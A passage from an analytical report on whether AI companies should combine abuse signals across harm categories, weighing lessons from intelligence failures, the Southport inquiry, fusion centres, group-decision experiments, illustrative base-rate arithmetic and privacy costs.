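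The police did have a category for such people. In June 2019 the Home Office and counterterrorism police had written to Prevent staff about "mixed, unclear or unstable" ideologies, and suggested treating an obsession with massacres as a possible warning sign. But the category achieved little. According to the letter, which Jenkyn reprints, Channel supported 8 per cent of people referred over Islamist or far-right extremism in 2017–18, but less than 1 per cent of those with unclear ideologies, which is fewer than 20 people from almost 2,000 referrals. The category resembles the leftover categories that Bowker and Star studied.

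Jenkyn worked from records and could not interview the officers, so he could not establish why they decided as they did. He found that they had mostly followed the policy of the time. One officer had handled all three referrals, which gave the case continuity but also, in Jenkyn's view, "a consistency in thinking". An AI company that put one person in charge of an account could have the same problem if nobody checked that person's first judgement. Staff also misspelt the boy's surname when they entered the second referral, and the supervisor who approved its closure could not find the first.

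The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry with many more witnesses and documents, said its most important conclusion was that no agency had accepted responsibility for the risk the attacker posed. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection with harm to children, and a service called Early Help with problems in families. The danger he posed to other people "fell between their respective remits".

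Bringing the agencies together did not solve this. On 17 December 2019, officials from Prevent, two police forces, social services and mental health services met staff from both his schools. They had much of the important evidence between them. Child protection rules required them to ask whether the boy or his brother was at risk of significant harm, and they concluded that neither was. At another meeting in January, someone said his school had been left "holding the baby".

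At other times the agencies did lack information. In March 2022 the police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The two probationary constables who dealt with the incident knew very little of his history and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that officers who adequately understood his history would have arrested him, and would probably have searched his home and found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison.

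The inquiry also blamed agencies for often excusing his behaviour because of his autism, although it stressed that autism in general should not be associated with violence. It blamed his parents for not telling the police when they learned in the final week that he was collecting weapons.

The government has accepted the inquiry's findings. According to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), a senior police officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral, and under the guidance, a clear ideology is not necessary. The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider which single agency should take charge of children who pose a high risk of serious harm.

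Accepting a case into the right programme is not enough either. Anderson (2025), in the official review *Lessons for Prevent*, examined Southport alongside the 2021 murder of the MP David Amess. Channel had accepted Amess's killer, an Islamist, years before the murder but closed his case within months.

### What merging the teams would have changed

The table compares how the agencies had divided their work, who could have put the evidence together and what a merger might have done.

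| Case | Main division | Who could have put the evidence together | Likely effect of a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Foreign and domestic agencies | The CIA knew about the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, and the FBI could search inside the country | Probably large for the search for the two men, small for the flight-school warnings |
| Fort Hood | Two FBI offices | San Diego had all the messages but had not linked them | Moderate, if it settled who decided |
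| Christmas Day 2009 | Several agencies with a shared centre | Analysts at the centre, who had access to most of it | Small, since much of the merging had already happened |
| Southport | Terrorism, child protection and family support | The officials at the December 2019 meeting had much of it | Uncertain without a duty to protect other people |

These estimates are judgements about events that did not happen. But unclear responsibility played a part in all four cases, while the way agencies classified the harm was the main problem only in Southport. That favours putting someone in charge of difficult cases over abolishing categories. An inquiry that looks for the person in charge will nearly always find that nobody was, so this evidence isn't overwhelming.

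No law separates an AI company's fraud and hacking teams the way American law and custom separated foreign intelligence from criminal investigation. Privacy rules and the special treatment of child abuse material still limit who can see what. A company can also ban an account on much less evidence than the police need for an arrest.

The number of cases puts the companies at a disadvantage. The FBI's Washington office had months to consider one army officer, whereas a company that bans tens of thousands of accounts a day would need software to choose which cases to assign to a specific person.

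### Why a meeting may not find the answer

Laboratory experiments help explain why people who hold the evidence between them can still miss what it means. In a set-up psychologists call a hidden profile, each member of a group gets part of the information, and the best choice becomes obvious only when the group combines the parts.

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good qualities, four bad and four neutral, while each rival had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every student read all of this information. In others, each student saw all four of the best candidate's faults but only two of his good qualities, a different two for each student. One rival looked better to these students because each of them saw all four of his good qualities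 and only one of his faults.

When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was split up in this way, only 24 per cent did, although the four students in each group still had all of it between them. In another version, the information was split so that students disagreed about the rival candidates at first, and 12 per cent of groups chose the best one. Discussion did not solve the problem, partly because people tended to talk about what they all already knew and what supported their first choice.

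Students who had read everything picked the best candidate 67 per cent of the time before any discussion, so one student with the whole file did much better than four students who each had a quarter of the crucial facts. For an AI company, this suggests that one reviewer who reads an account's full record may be more useful than a meeting of specialists who have each read only their own flag.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than facts known to only one member. The gap was two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they mentioned a larger share of the facts that only one member knew. Whether they talked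 in person or through a computer made no difference.

These experiments make the task easier than a real investigation because the researchers have put a right answer in the materials and the group knows it has to choose somebody. A fraud reviewer is usually looking at an ordinary customer and has no reason to think a colleague holds other evidence of the same crime. But specialists may know what to ask each other, unlike students choosing a president. The studies are good evidence that putting people in one room is not enough to make them pool what they know, but they are a poor guide to how many offenders a company would catch by pooling information better.

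### Structure, noise and the limits of reform

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 23 chances to disrupt the September 11 plot, 11 for the CIA and 12 for the FBI. She argued that the agencies missed them because their organisation had not adapted after the Cold War. Their structures kept information apart, their cultures discouraged sharing it, and their promotion systems rewarded other things. Official and independent studies in the decade before the attacks had made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence, but the government fully carried out only 35.

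Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian, gave a different explanation of surprise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had plenty of signs that Japan was preparing for war in 1941. In her view, they failed to foresee the attack on Hawaii because of "a plethora of irrelevant" materials. She called the useful clues "signals" and the rest "noise".

There was also a lot of noise in 2001. Reports of terrorist threats rose that spring to their highest level since the millennium. In March the White House's counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, sensibly warned that terrorists might attack Pennsylvania Avenue with a truck bomb, but the September 11 attackers used hijacked planes.

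Zegart's and Wohlstetter's explanations predict different results from a merger. If Zegart is right that structure hides the evidence, a merged team should catch more offenders because its reviewers can see more of it. If Wohlstetter is right that noise hides it, a merged team may do no better, and could do worse, because each reviewer has to sort through several teams' false alarms. The handling of the two hijackers is the part of September 11 that best fits Zegart's explanation. Abdulmutallab's case fits Wohlstetter's, because his name was one of half a million in a database. Zegart could reasonably reply that the new centre changed the structure but left much of the culture alone.

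Richard Betts, another political scientist, doubts that any reform can do more than reduce the number of failures. In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, he argued that every remedy has drawbacks. If an agency issues more warnings, people learn to ignore them, and if it appoints somebody to argue against every consensus, dissent soon becomes a ritual. Hammond makes a similar point about organisation charts when he argues that every structure keeps some information apart.

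Betts is probably right about the general pattern, but it is hard to imagine a failure that would count against his view. Even if he is right, any particular mistake may still have been avoidable. The CIA, for example, could have put Mihdhar on a watchlist in January 2000 with almost no effort. Some offenders will always escape, but easy fixes are still worth trying first.

### The warnings that came to nothing

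All of these accounts begin with a disaster and work backwards, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. Even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, they could not ignore it.

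People who run inquiries know about hindsight bias, but knowing about it does not remove it. The 9/11 Commission was aware of it and quoted Wohlstetter's remark that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". It also noted that al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, which helps explain why the government had put less effort into fighting it than into containing Serbia.

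A second problem is the missing comparison group. An inquiry examines the boy who searched for school shootings and later killed three children, but not the other children who made similar searches, worried their teachers and never hurt anyone. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether the police ignored an alarming pattern or made a decision that would have been right in nearly every similar case.

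Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, says in its *Prevent Learning Review* that more than a third of referrals involve a vulnerable person with no ideology and no terrorism risk. It argues that officers are right to close such cases and that being referred causes anxiety. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion and does not follow up what happened to these people. But Jenkyn, who wants officers to take these cases more seriously, also warns against a system that refers "everyone with a complex need".

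*The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* notes that someone had proposed referring the man who committed the 2021 Plymouth murders to Prevent, and that officials had not considered him a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology. The resemblance to the Southport case is troubling and justifies a closer look. But both cases are known because people died, so they cannot show how often similar warnings lead to violence.

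A better study would follow everyone whose referral police closed in a given year for lack of an ideology, and count the violent crimes they committed over the next five years. It would do the same for people referred with a clear ideology. If the first group proved just as dangerous, officers would have been giving ideology too much weight. The study would also show how many harmless people Prevent would have to deal with for each attack it might stop.

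AI companies could draw the sample for such a study more easily than the police could, provided they keep dismissed flags long enough. They could pick closed cases at random instead of studying only those that came to light after a disaster. Following up would be much harder, because a company rarely finds out what a user did after the chat ended.

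## What combining signals across categories gains and costs

Inquiries into attacks rarely count the people who showed similar warning signs and harmed nobody. A company that combines signals from several harm categories has to count such people, because harmless users vastly outnumber offenders. The example below uses invented figures.

### A hundred million accounts

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to hybrid actors. It looks for fraud, hacking, harassment and child exploitation, and has one weak signal for each, such as a message that sounds slightly like a scam. In a given month, each signal appears in 30 per cent of hybrid actors' accounts and 5 per cent of everyone else's.

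If reviewers opened every account with the fraud signal, they would find 3,000 hybrid actors among about 5 million ordinary accounts, so roughly one flag in 1,700 would be correct.

Now suppose they open only accounts with all four signals, and that within each group, having one signal doesn't change the chance of having another. The chance of having all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.81 per cent, for a hybrid actor, and 0.000625 per cent for anyone else. The rule flags 81 hybrid actors and 625 other users. So 11.5 per cent of the flags are correct, about 190 times the earlier share, but the company misses more than 99 per cent of hybrid actors.

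Each signal is six times as common among hybrid actors as among other accounts, so each one multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a hybrid actor by six. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and four signals together multiply them by 1,296, to about 1 to 8.

Real signals are seldom independent, because the same legitimate work can trip several of them. A thriller writer may ask how con artists choose their victims, how ransomware spreads and what a stalker would put in a letter. Moderators paste in abusive messages all day, and a researcher studying the Com would touch all four subjects in a week. Suppose that one ordinary user in a thousand does work like this and trips each signal half the time. One in 16 of them will trip all four, which adds about 6,250 innocent people to those flagged and means that only 1.2 per cent of flags are correct.

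The table shows what happens if the company asks for fewer signals.

| Signals required | Hybrid actors flagged | Others flagged, if all ordinary users are alike | Flags that are right | Others flagged, with the writers and researchers | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 7,599 | 18.5 million | 0.04% | 18.6 million | 0.04% |
| At least two | 3,483 | 1.4 million | 0.25% | 1.5 million | 0.24% |
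| At least three | 837 | 48,100 | 1.7% | 79,300 | 1.0% |
| All four | 81 | 625 | 11.5% | 6,870 | 1.2% |

With the writers and researchers included, requiring a fourth signal misses nine in ten of the offenders that three signals would find. Accuracy barely improves because novelists are more likely than hybrid actors to trip any given signal. Novelists outnumber hybrid actors by ten to one before any signals are checked, and by 77 to one among accounts that trip all four.

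The example understates how well pooling can work because it assumes all hybrid actors are equally likely to trip each signal. Suppose half of them were careless and tripped each signal 50 per cent of the time, while the other half tripped each only 10 per cent of the time. The average would still be 30 per cent, but the four-signal rule would find 313 hybrid actors instead of 81, nearly all of them careless, and 4.4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

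### When pooling pays

Stronger signals improve the result a great deal. Suppose each signal appears in 80 per cent of hybrid actors' accounts and only 1 per cent of ordinary accounts. A rule that flags accounts with at least three of the four signals would catch 8,192 of the 10,000 offenders and about 400 ordinary users, so 95 per cent of its flags would be correct.

But if the writers and researchers still triggered each signal half the time, they would add about 31,000 flags and lower that figure to 21 per cent. The classifiers would have to recognise fiction and research well enough to flag these users only a tenth of the time to bring it back above 90 per cent. Pooling is therefore worthwhile when the signals are strong and innocent people rarely cross categories. A company with weak classifiers might do better to train each one to recognise crime novels before adding their scores together.

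The value of a flag also depends on what the company does with it. Banning people on flags that are right 1 per cent of the time would be indefensible, but reading their accounts might be defensible. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each account with at least three weak signals, the whole list would take about 13,400 hours. It would contain 837 offenders, so finding each one would take 16 hours, assuming the reviewer recognised them. That time is easier to justify if the offender is blackmailing children than if he is selling fake followers. Staff would also read the conversations of some 79,000 innocent people.

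### Five remedies

A pooled score is one way to combine the evidence. The others leave more of the judgement to people, or combine evidence across accounts instead of types of harm.

| Remedy | What changes | Which failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | Software adds signals from every category | Several weak signals, each below its own threshold | Flags innocent people who work across categories |
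| Shared case file | A reviewer sees an account's other flags and past decisions | A reviewer judges one flag without its context | Busy reviewers may not read it |
| Named owner | One person decides cases that cross categories | Nobody takes responsibility | Can handle only a few cases |
| Clustering | Software groups accounts that behave alike | One operation looks like many unrelated users | Similar behaviour may be innocent |
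| Attribution before a ban | Investigators work out which organisation is behind the accounts, then act on all of them | The rest of an operation survives each ban | The harm may continue while they investigate |

The shared case file looks like the best place to start. It requires no new predictions about anyone, and a company could show it only when a reviewer already has a reason to open the account. It would also help innocent people, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague dismissed three flags because the user is writing a novel will probably dismiss the fourth. A pooled score would count all four flags against the user unless someone designed it to learn from dismissals.

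Having the file does not ensure that anyone reads it, as the Christmas Day bomb plot showed, so it works best with a named owner. How much an owner adds depends on the size of the company. In TSPA's outline, a company with fewer than 10,000 employees may have only one manager and up to four investigators. A team that small hardly needs a special owner for mixed cases.

In a larger company, the owner of a case needs authority beyond the safety team. TSPA notes that technical attacks, such as injecting commands into a database to steal customers' data, may fall outside trust and safety. An investigator may also rely on data scientists who report to a different manager. If a blackmailer is also a hacker, an owner who can direct only fraud and child-safety reviewers cannot assign anyone to investigate the hacking.

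Clustering and attribution deal with unlinked accounts, a problem that the example leaves out by assuming that each offender has only one.

### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic has published the most about clustering and attribution. In one case it traced about 70 invented news sites to a single Claude account belonging to a French advertising agency. Someone had registered the sites' addresses within ten weeks of each other and hosted them all in the same place. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Neither the hosting nor the timing depends on the type of harm.

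Habits can also connect accounts. A man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. His software always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern that would be easy to search for. Workers for an Iranian opposition movement did not share account infrastructure, so payment or network records might not have linked them, but they gave Claude the same instructions, including lists of banned words and approved sources. Anthropic says it now builds detectors around such "behavioral signatures".

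A detector like this will also group people who have done nothing wrong. Two hundred students may paste in the same essay question on the same evening, and a marketing agency may use one template for all its clients. Being in a cluster is therefore a poor reason to ban an account, though it is a good reason to review the clustered accounts together.

Anthropic describes attribution most clearly in its work against distillation by Chinese AI companies. It tries to identify the organisation behind proxy accounts so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly linking an account to one organisation did not always explain all of the account's activity.

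Waiting to identify the organisation is reasonable when the harm is copying a model, but would be much harder to justify if the accounts were being used to threaten a child.

Attribution can also lead a company to ban accounts that did only harmless work. Anthropic found nine accounts linked to a group of Russian freelancers who were designing a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance jobs. Anthropic says that in its weapons-development cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, so it presumably banned all nine. The decision was easier because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the country where these users were. In a permitted country, a company would have to decide whether to ban the eight harmless accounts because of what was done on the ninth.

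Sometimes a company removes an operation without noticing what it was for. Most of the dating-app studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts. That cuts off access regardless of the type of harm, but unless somebody investigates further, the victims and other AI companies don't learn about the fraud.

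Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. These checks give it firmer evidence for linking accounts, though criminals have learned to hijack other people's checks.

There is less public evidence of the other three remedies. The closest example of a pooled score is the score Guru and colleagues gave banned hackers. Anthropic's account summaries and OpenAI's review of patterns over time resemble parts of a shared case file. No major AI company seems to have announced a named owner for mixed cases. OpenAI describes several operations as networks, which suggests some kind of clustering, but Google has published much less about its investigations.

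### The case against joining the records

A system that looks for people whose conversations cross categories will tend to find victims, which raises a privacy objection to keeping combined records. A teenager who is being blackmailed might tell a chatbot about sexual images, a hacked account, a demand for money and a wish to hurt himself. He would set off signals in several categories because several crimes had happened to him. A woman whose former husband is stalking her would also set off signals in several categories, as would a lawyer or journalist who helps her.

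Conversations that may each be harmless to disclose alone can together reveal a user's illness, debt, court case and the name of someone they fear. Although the company already holds these conversations, joining them creates a new finding that the user looks suspicious in four ways, and the user probably doesn't know that finding exists.

Combined records also need to be kept for months, because an offender's fraud and his threats may be that far apart. Keeping them that long affects accuracy as well as privacy. In the illustrative example, the signals covered one month. If the company kept them for a year, and each month were independent of the last, the chance that an ordinary user had triggered a given signal at least once would rise from 5 per cent to 46 per cent. About 9,460 of the 10,000 hybrid actors would have all four signals on file, but so would 4.5 million ordinary users. Unless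 old flags expire or count for less, long retention makes nearly everyone look slightly suspicious.

A company's promise to look only at people with many flags is not enough, because the longer it keeps records, the more people will have many flags. Zero data retention protects these users, even though a few offenders exploit it.

The strongest objection may be that records can be kept after they have served their purpose and then used for something else. A company could assemble files to catch blackmailers and later receive a court order for the files of everyone who had discussed abortion or a protest. New owners of the company could use the files to set prices or refuse customers. A thief who stole them could learn who was frightened and of what. The company might sincerely intend to follow its privacy policy and still be unable to prevent this, because it does not control what governments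 will demand in ten years.

AI companies already see uses for their records beyond enforcing their rules. In its discussion of biological research, Anthropic says that scientists inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and that early insight into their work could help with advocacy, policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. It had searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search may well have been justified, given what an engineered virus could do, but investigators examined a good deal of innocent work to find a few projects that worried them, and the company treated its users' conversations as intelligence.

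People such as Moonshot's customers may not know which company has their data. Xiaomi and DeepSeek also passed users' conversations to Claude, some of which included names, email addresses or passwords. If Anthropic pooled everything that arrived on an account, it would be building files on people who had never agreed to use its service.

Companies can address some of these objections. They can delete dismissed flags after a short time, restrict who may see a combined file, log each time someone opens one and tell users that such files exist. They can also wait until a reviewer has confirmed one serious violation before looking at the other categories. But these safeguards have drawbacks. If a company keeps only the flag and deletes the conversation, it holds less private information, but nobody can later check whether the flag was a mistake. Waiting for a confirmed violation means missing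 the cases where every signal is weak, which are the ones where pooling seemed most useful.

On balance, the objection is very strong against scoring every user, but much weaker against opening a broader investigation of someone who has already broken a serious rule.

### What the Senate found at the fusion centres

The United States has tried combining records on a national scale through fusion centres. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes these as offices where police and other public agencies collect information, some of it about private citizens, and share it with each other, the federal government and often private companies. The centres date from 2003, and federal grants partly fund them. Clark reports that there were 77 by 2012.

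In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year inquiry into anti-terror data centres, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). The subcommittee's staff examined the intelligence reports that officials at the centres had drafted for the Department of Homeland Security over 13 months in 2009 and 2010.

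| What the subcommittee counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Draft reports | 610 |
| Drafts that the department cancelled | 188 |
| Unclassified reports that it published | 386 |
| Published unclassified reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 |

The department had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy. Of the unclassified reports it did publish, about three-quarters had no evident link to terrorism, although countering terrorism was the main reason for funding the centres. One report was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine, and others described American citizens speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting. Homeland Security could not say exactly what it had spent, and estimates of the federal money ranged from less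 than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

The subcommittee concluded that the centres had not produced useful intelligence for federal counterterrorism. Unlike the inquiries into September 11 and Southport, which started with a disaster, the subcommittee reviewed every report from a fixed period, so it could see the useless warnings as well as the good ones.

Many people rejected the Senate report's conclusion about fusion centres. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, said the centres had "played a significant role in many recent terrorism cases" and generated hundreds of tips and leads behind current FBI investigations, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012). Homeland Security, which had credited the centres with helping to uncover the 2009 plot against the New York subway, called the report outdated, inaccurate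 and too narrow. It said the staff had looked at what the centres wrote and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal officials. An official at the National Governors Association also said the information was old.

Peter King, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, thought the findings too sweeping, according to his committee's *Chairman King Statement on Fusion Center Report from Senate Subcommittee*. But Susan Collins, the senior Republican on Lieberman's Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, called the investigation an important contribution. In that committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report*, she also asked for clearer budgets, better measures of performance and proper training for analysts.

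The criticism of the method is fair, because a phone call between two officers who met at a fusion centre would never appear among the 610 drafts. But Lieberman's hundreds of leads do not settle the matter either, because a lead can open an investigation that finds nothing, and the FBI might have received some of the same tips without the centres. Neither side compared places that had a fusion centre with similar places without one. PolitiFact gave some weight to the subcommittee's long, bipartisan inquiry but thought the objections made sweeping generalisations difficult.

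Later evaluations did not fill this gap. GAO, the audit office of Congress, interviewed staff at 10 of 78 centres and examined an annual assessment of whether centres could receive, analyse and pass on information about threats. A centre could do well on that assessment without ever identifying anyone dangerous.

The ACLU's objection was not only about effectiveness. In an ACLU announcement, Michael German, who worked for the organisation, said he hoped new rules would forbid "intelligence collection without reasonable suspicion of criminal activity". An AI company could adopt a version of this standard by refusing to combine a user's records until it had good evidence of at least one violation.

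Fusion centres are an imperfect comparison because their officers chose what to write down, whereas an AI company's software would apply the same test to every account. A company also cannot arrest anyone. But a second check stopped the 188 cancelled drafts only after officials had collected the information, and the subcommittee criticised the department for keeping rejected drafts. A company could create the same problem, and would overlook it if it counted only wrongful bans.

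### An audit a company could run

Supporters and critics of the fusion centres argued because they lacked a comparison. An AI company could make one by searching its own records for the earlier, weaker flags that the divided-evidence view predicts. The comparison would need five groups of accounts.

| Group | How to choose it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid actors | From court records, outside tips and full investigations, never from the number of flags | Whether earlier flags existed in other categories |
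| Matched ordinary accounts | Five for each hybrid actor, with the same age, activity, product, language and country | Whether any busy account collects such flags |
| Offenders with one type of harm | From earlier bans, matched in the same way | Whether crossing categories leaves a distinctive trace |
| Writers, moderators and researchers | From accounts that reviewers have already cleared | How often innocent work crosses categories |
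| Random accounts | A million or more, counted by software without anyone reading them | How many people a new rule would flag |

For each hybrid actor, the company would search the six months before the flag that started the investigation. It should not count back from the ban, because investigators often find further violations once they start looking, and those would look like early warnings. It would search the same six months for each matched account. Where the company had deleted records, it should mark the result as unknown rather than as no flags.

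The random group has to be so large because rare mistakes are easy to miss in a small sample. If a company checked 1,000 ordinary accounts and found none with flags in three categories, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, which is 300,000 people among 100 million.

A large difference between the groups can also mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of the hybrid actors had earlier flags in two other categories, compared with 2 per cent of the ordinary accounts. That would be good evidence that the flags were related to the offending. But suppose also that only one in every 10,000 accounts belonged to a hybrid actor. Out of 100 million accounts, a rule based on those earlier flags would pick out 6,000 offenders and 2 million ordinary users, so it would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The company should calculate this percentage from the real proportion of offenders, or its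 best estimate, and not from the audit's sample, in which offenders are far more common.

Counting flags would show whether the evidence existed, but not whether anyone could have used it. To test that, the company could mix the hybrid actors' files with those of the matched accounts, remove every sign of what happened later, and give them to reviewers who do not know which are which. Some reviewers would see one flag at a time, as a specialist might, while others would see all the flags on the account. Each would decide whether to dismiss the case, investigate further or recommend a ban.

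If the second set of reviewers caught many more offenders without recommending action against many more innocent people, the company would have a strong reason to introduce a shared case file. If they caught no more offenders, the flags were probably too weak to help. If they flagged more offenders but also more innocent people, the company would have to decide how many innocent users it was willing to investigate for each offender. It should set that number before anyone sees the results.

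TSPA says large companies may have an intelligence team that studies abuse at scale, separate from the investigators who handle individual cases. That team would be well placed to run the audit. In smaller companies the same few people do both jobs, so the audit may wait when urgent cases arrive. An outside auditor could run it instead, as long as the flags and files stayed on the company's systems and the auditor took away only totals.

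The audit would still miss hybrid actors whom nobody has caught, and they may be more careful than those who have been. The company could reduce this bias by giving priority to offenders it learned about from the police, journalists or other companies, because finding them did not depend on its own detectors.
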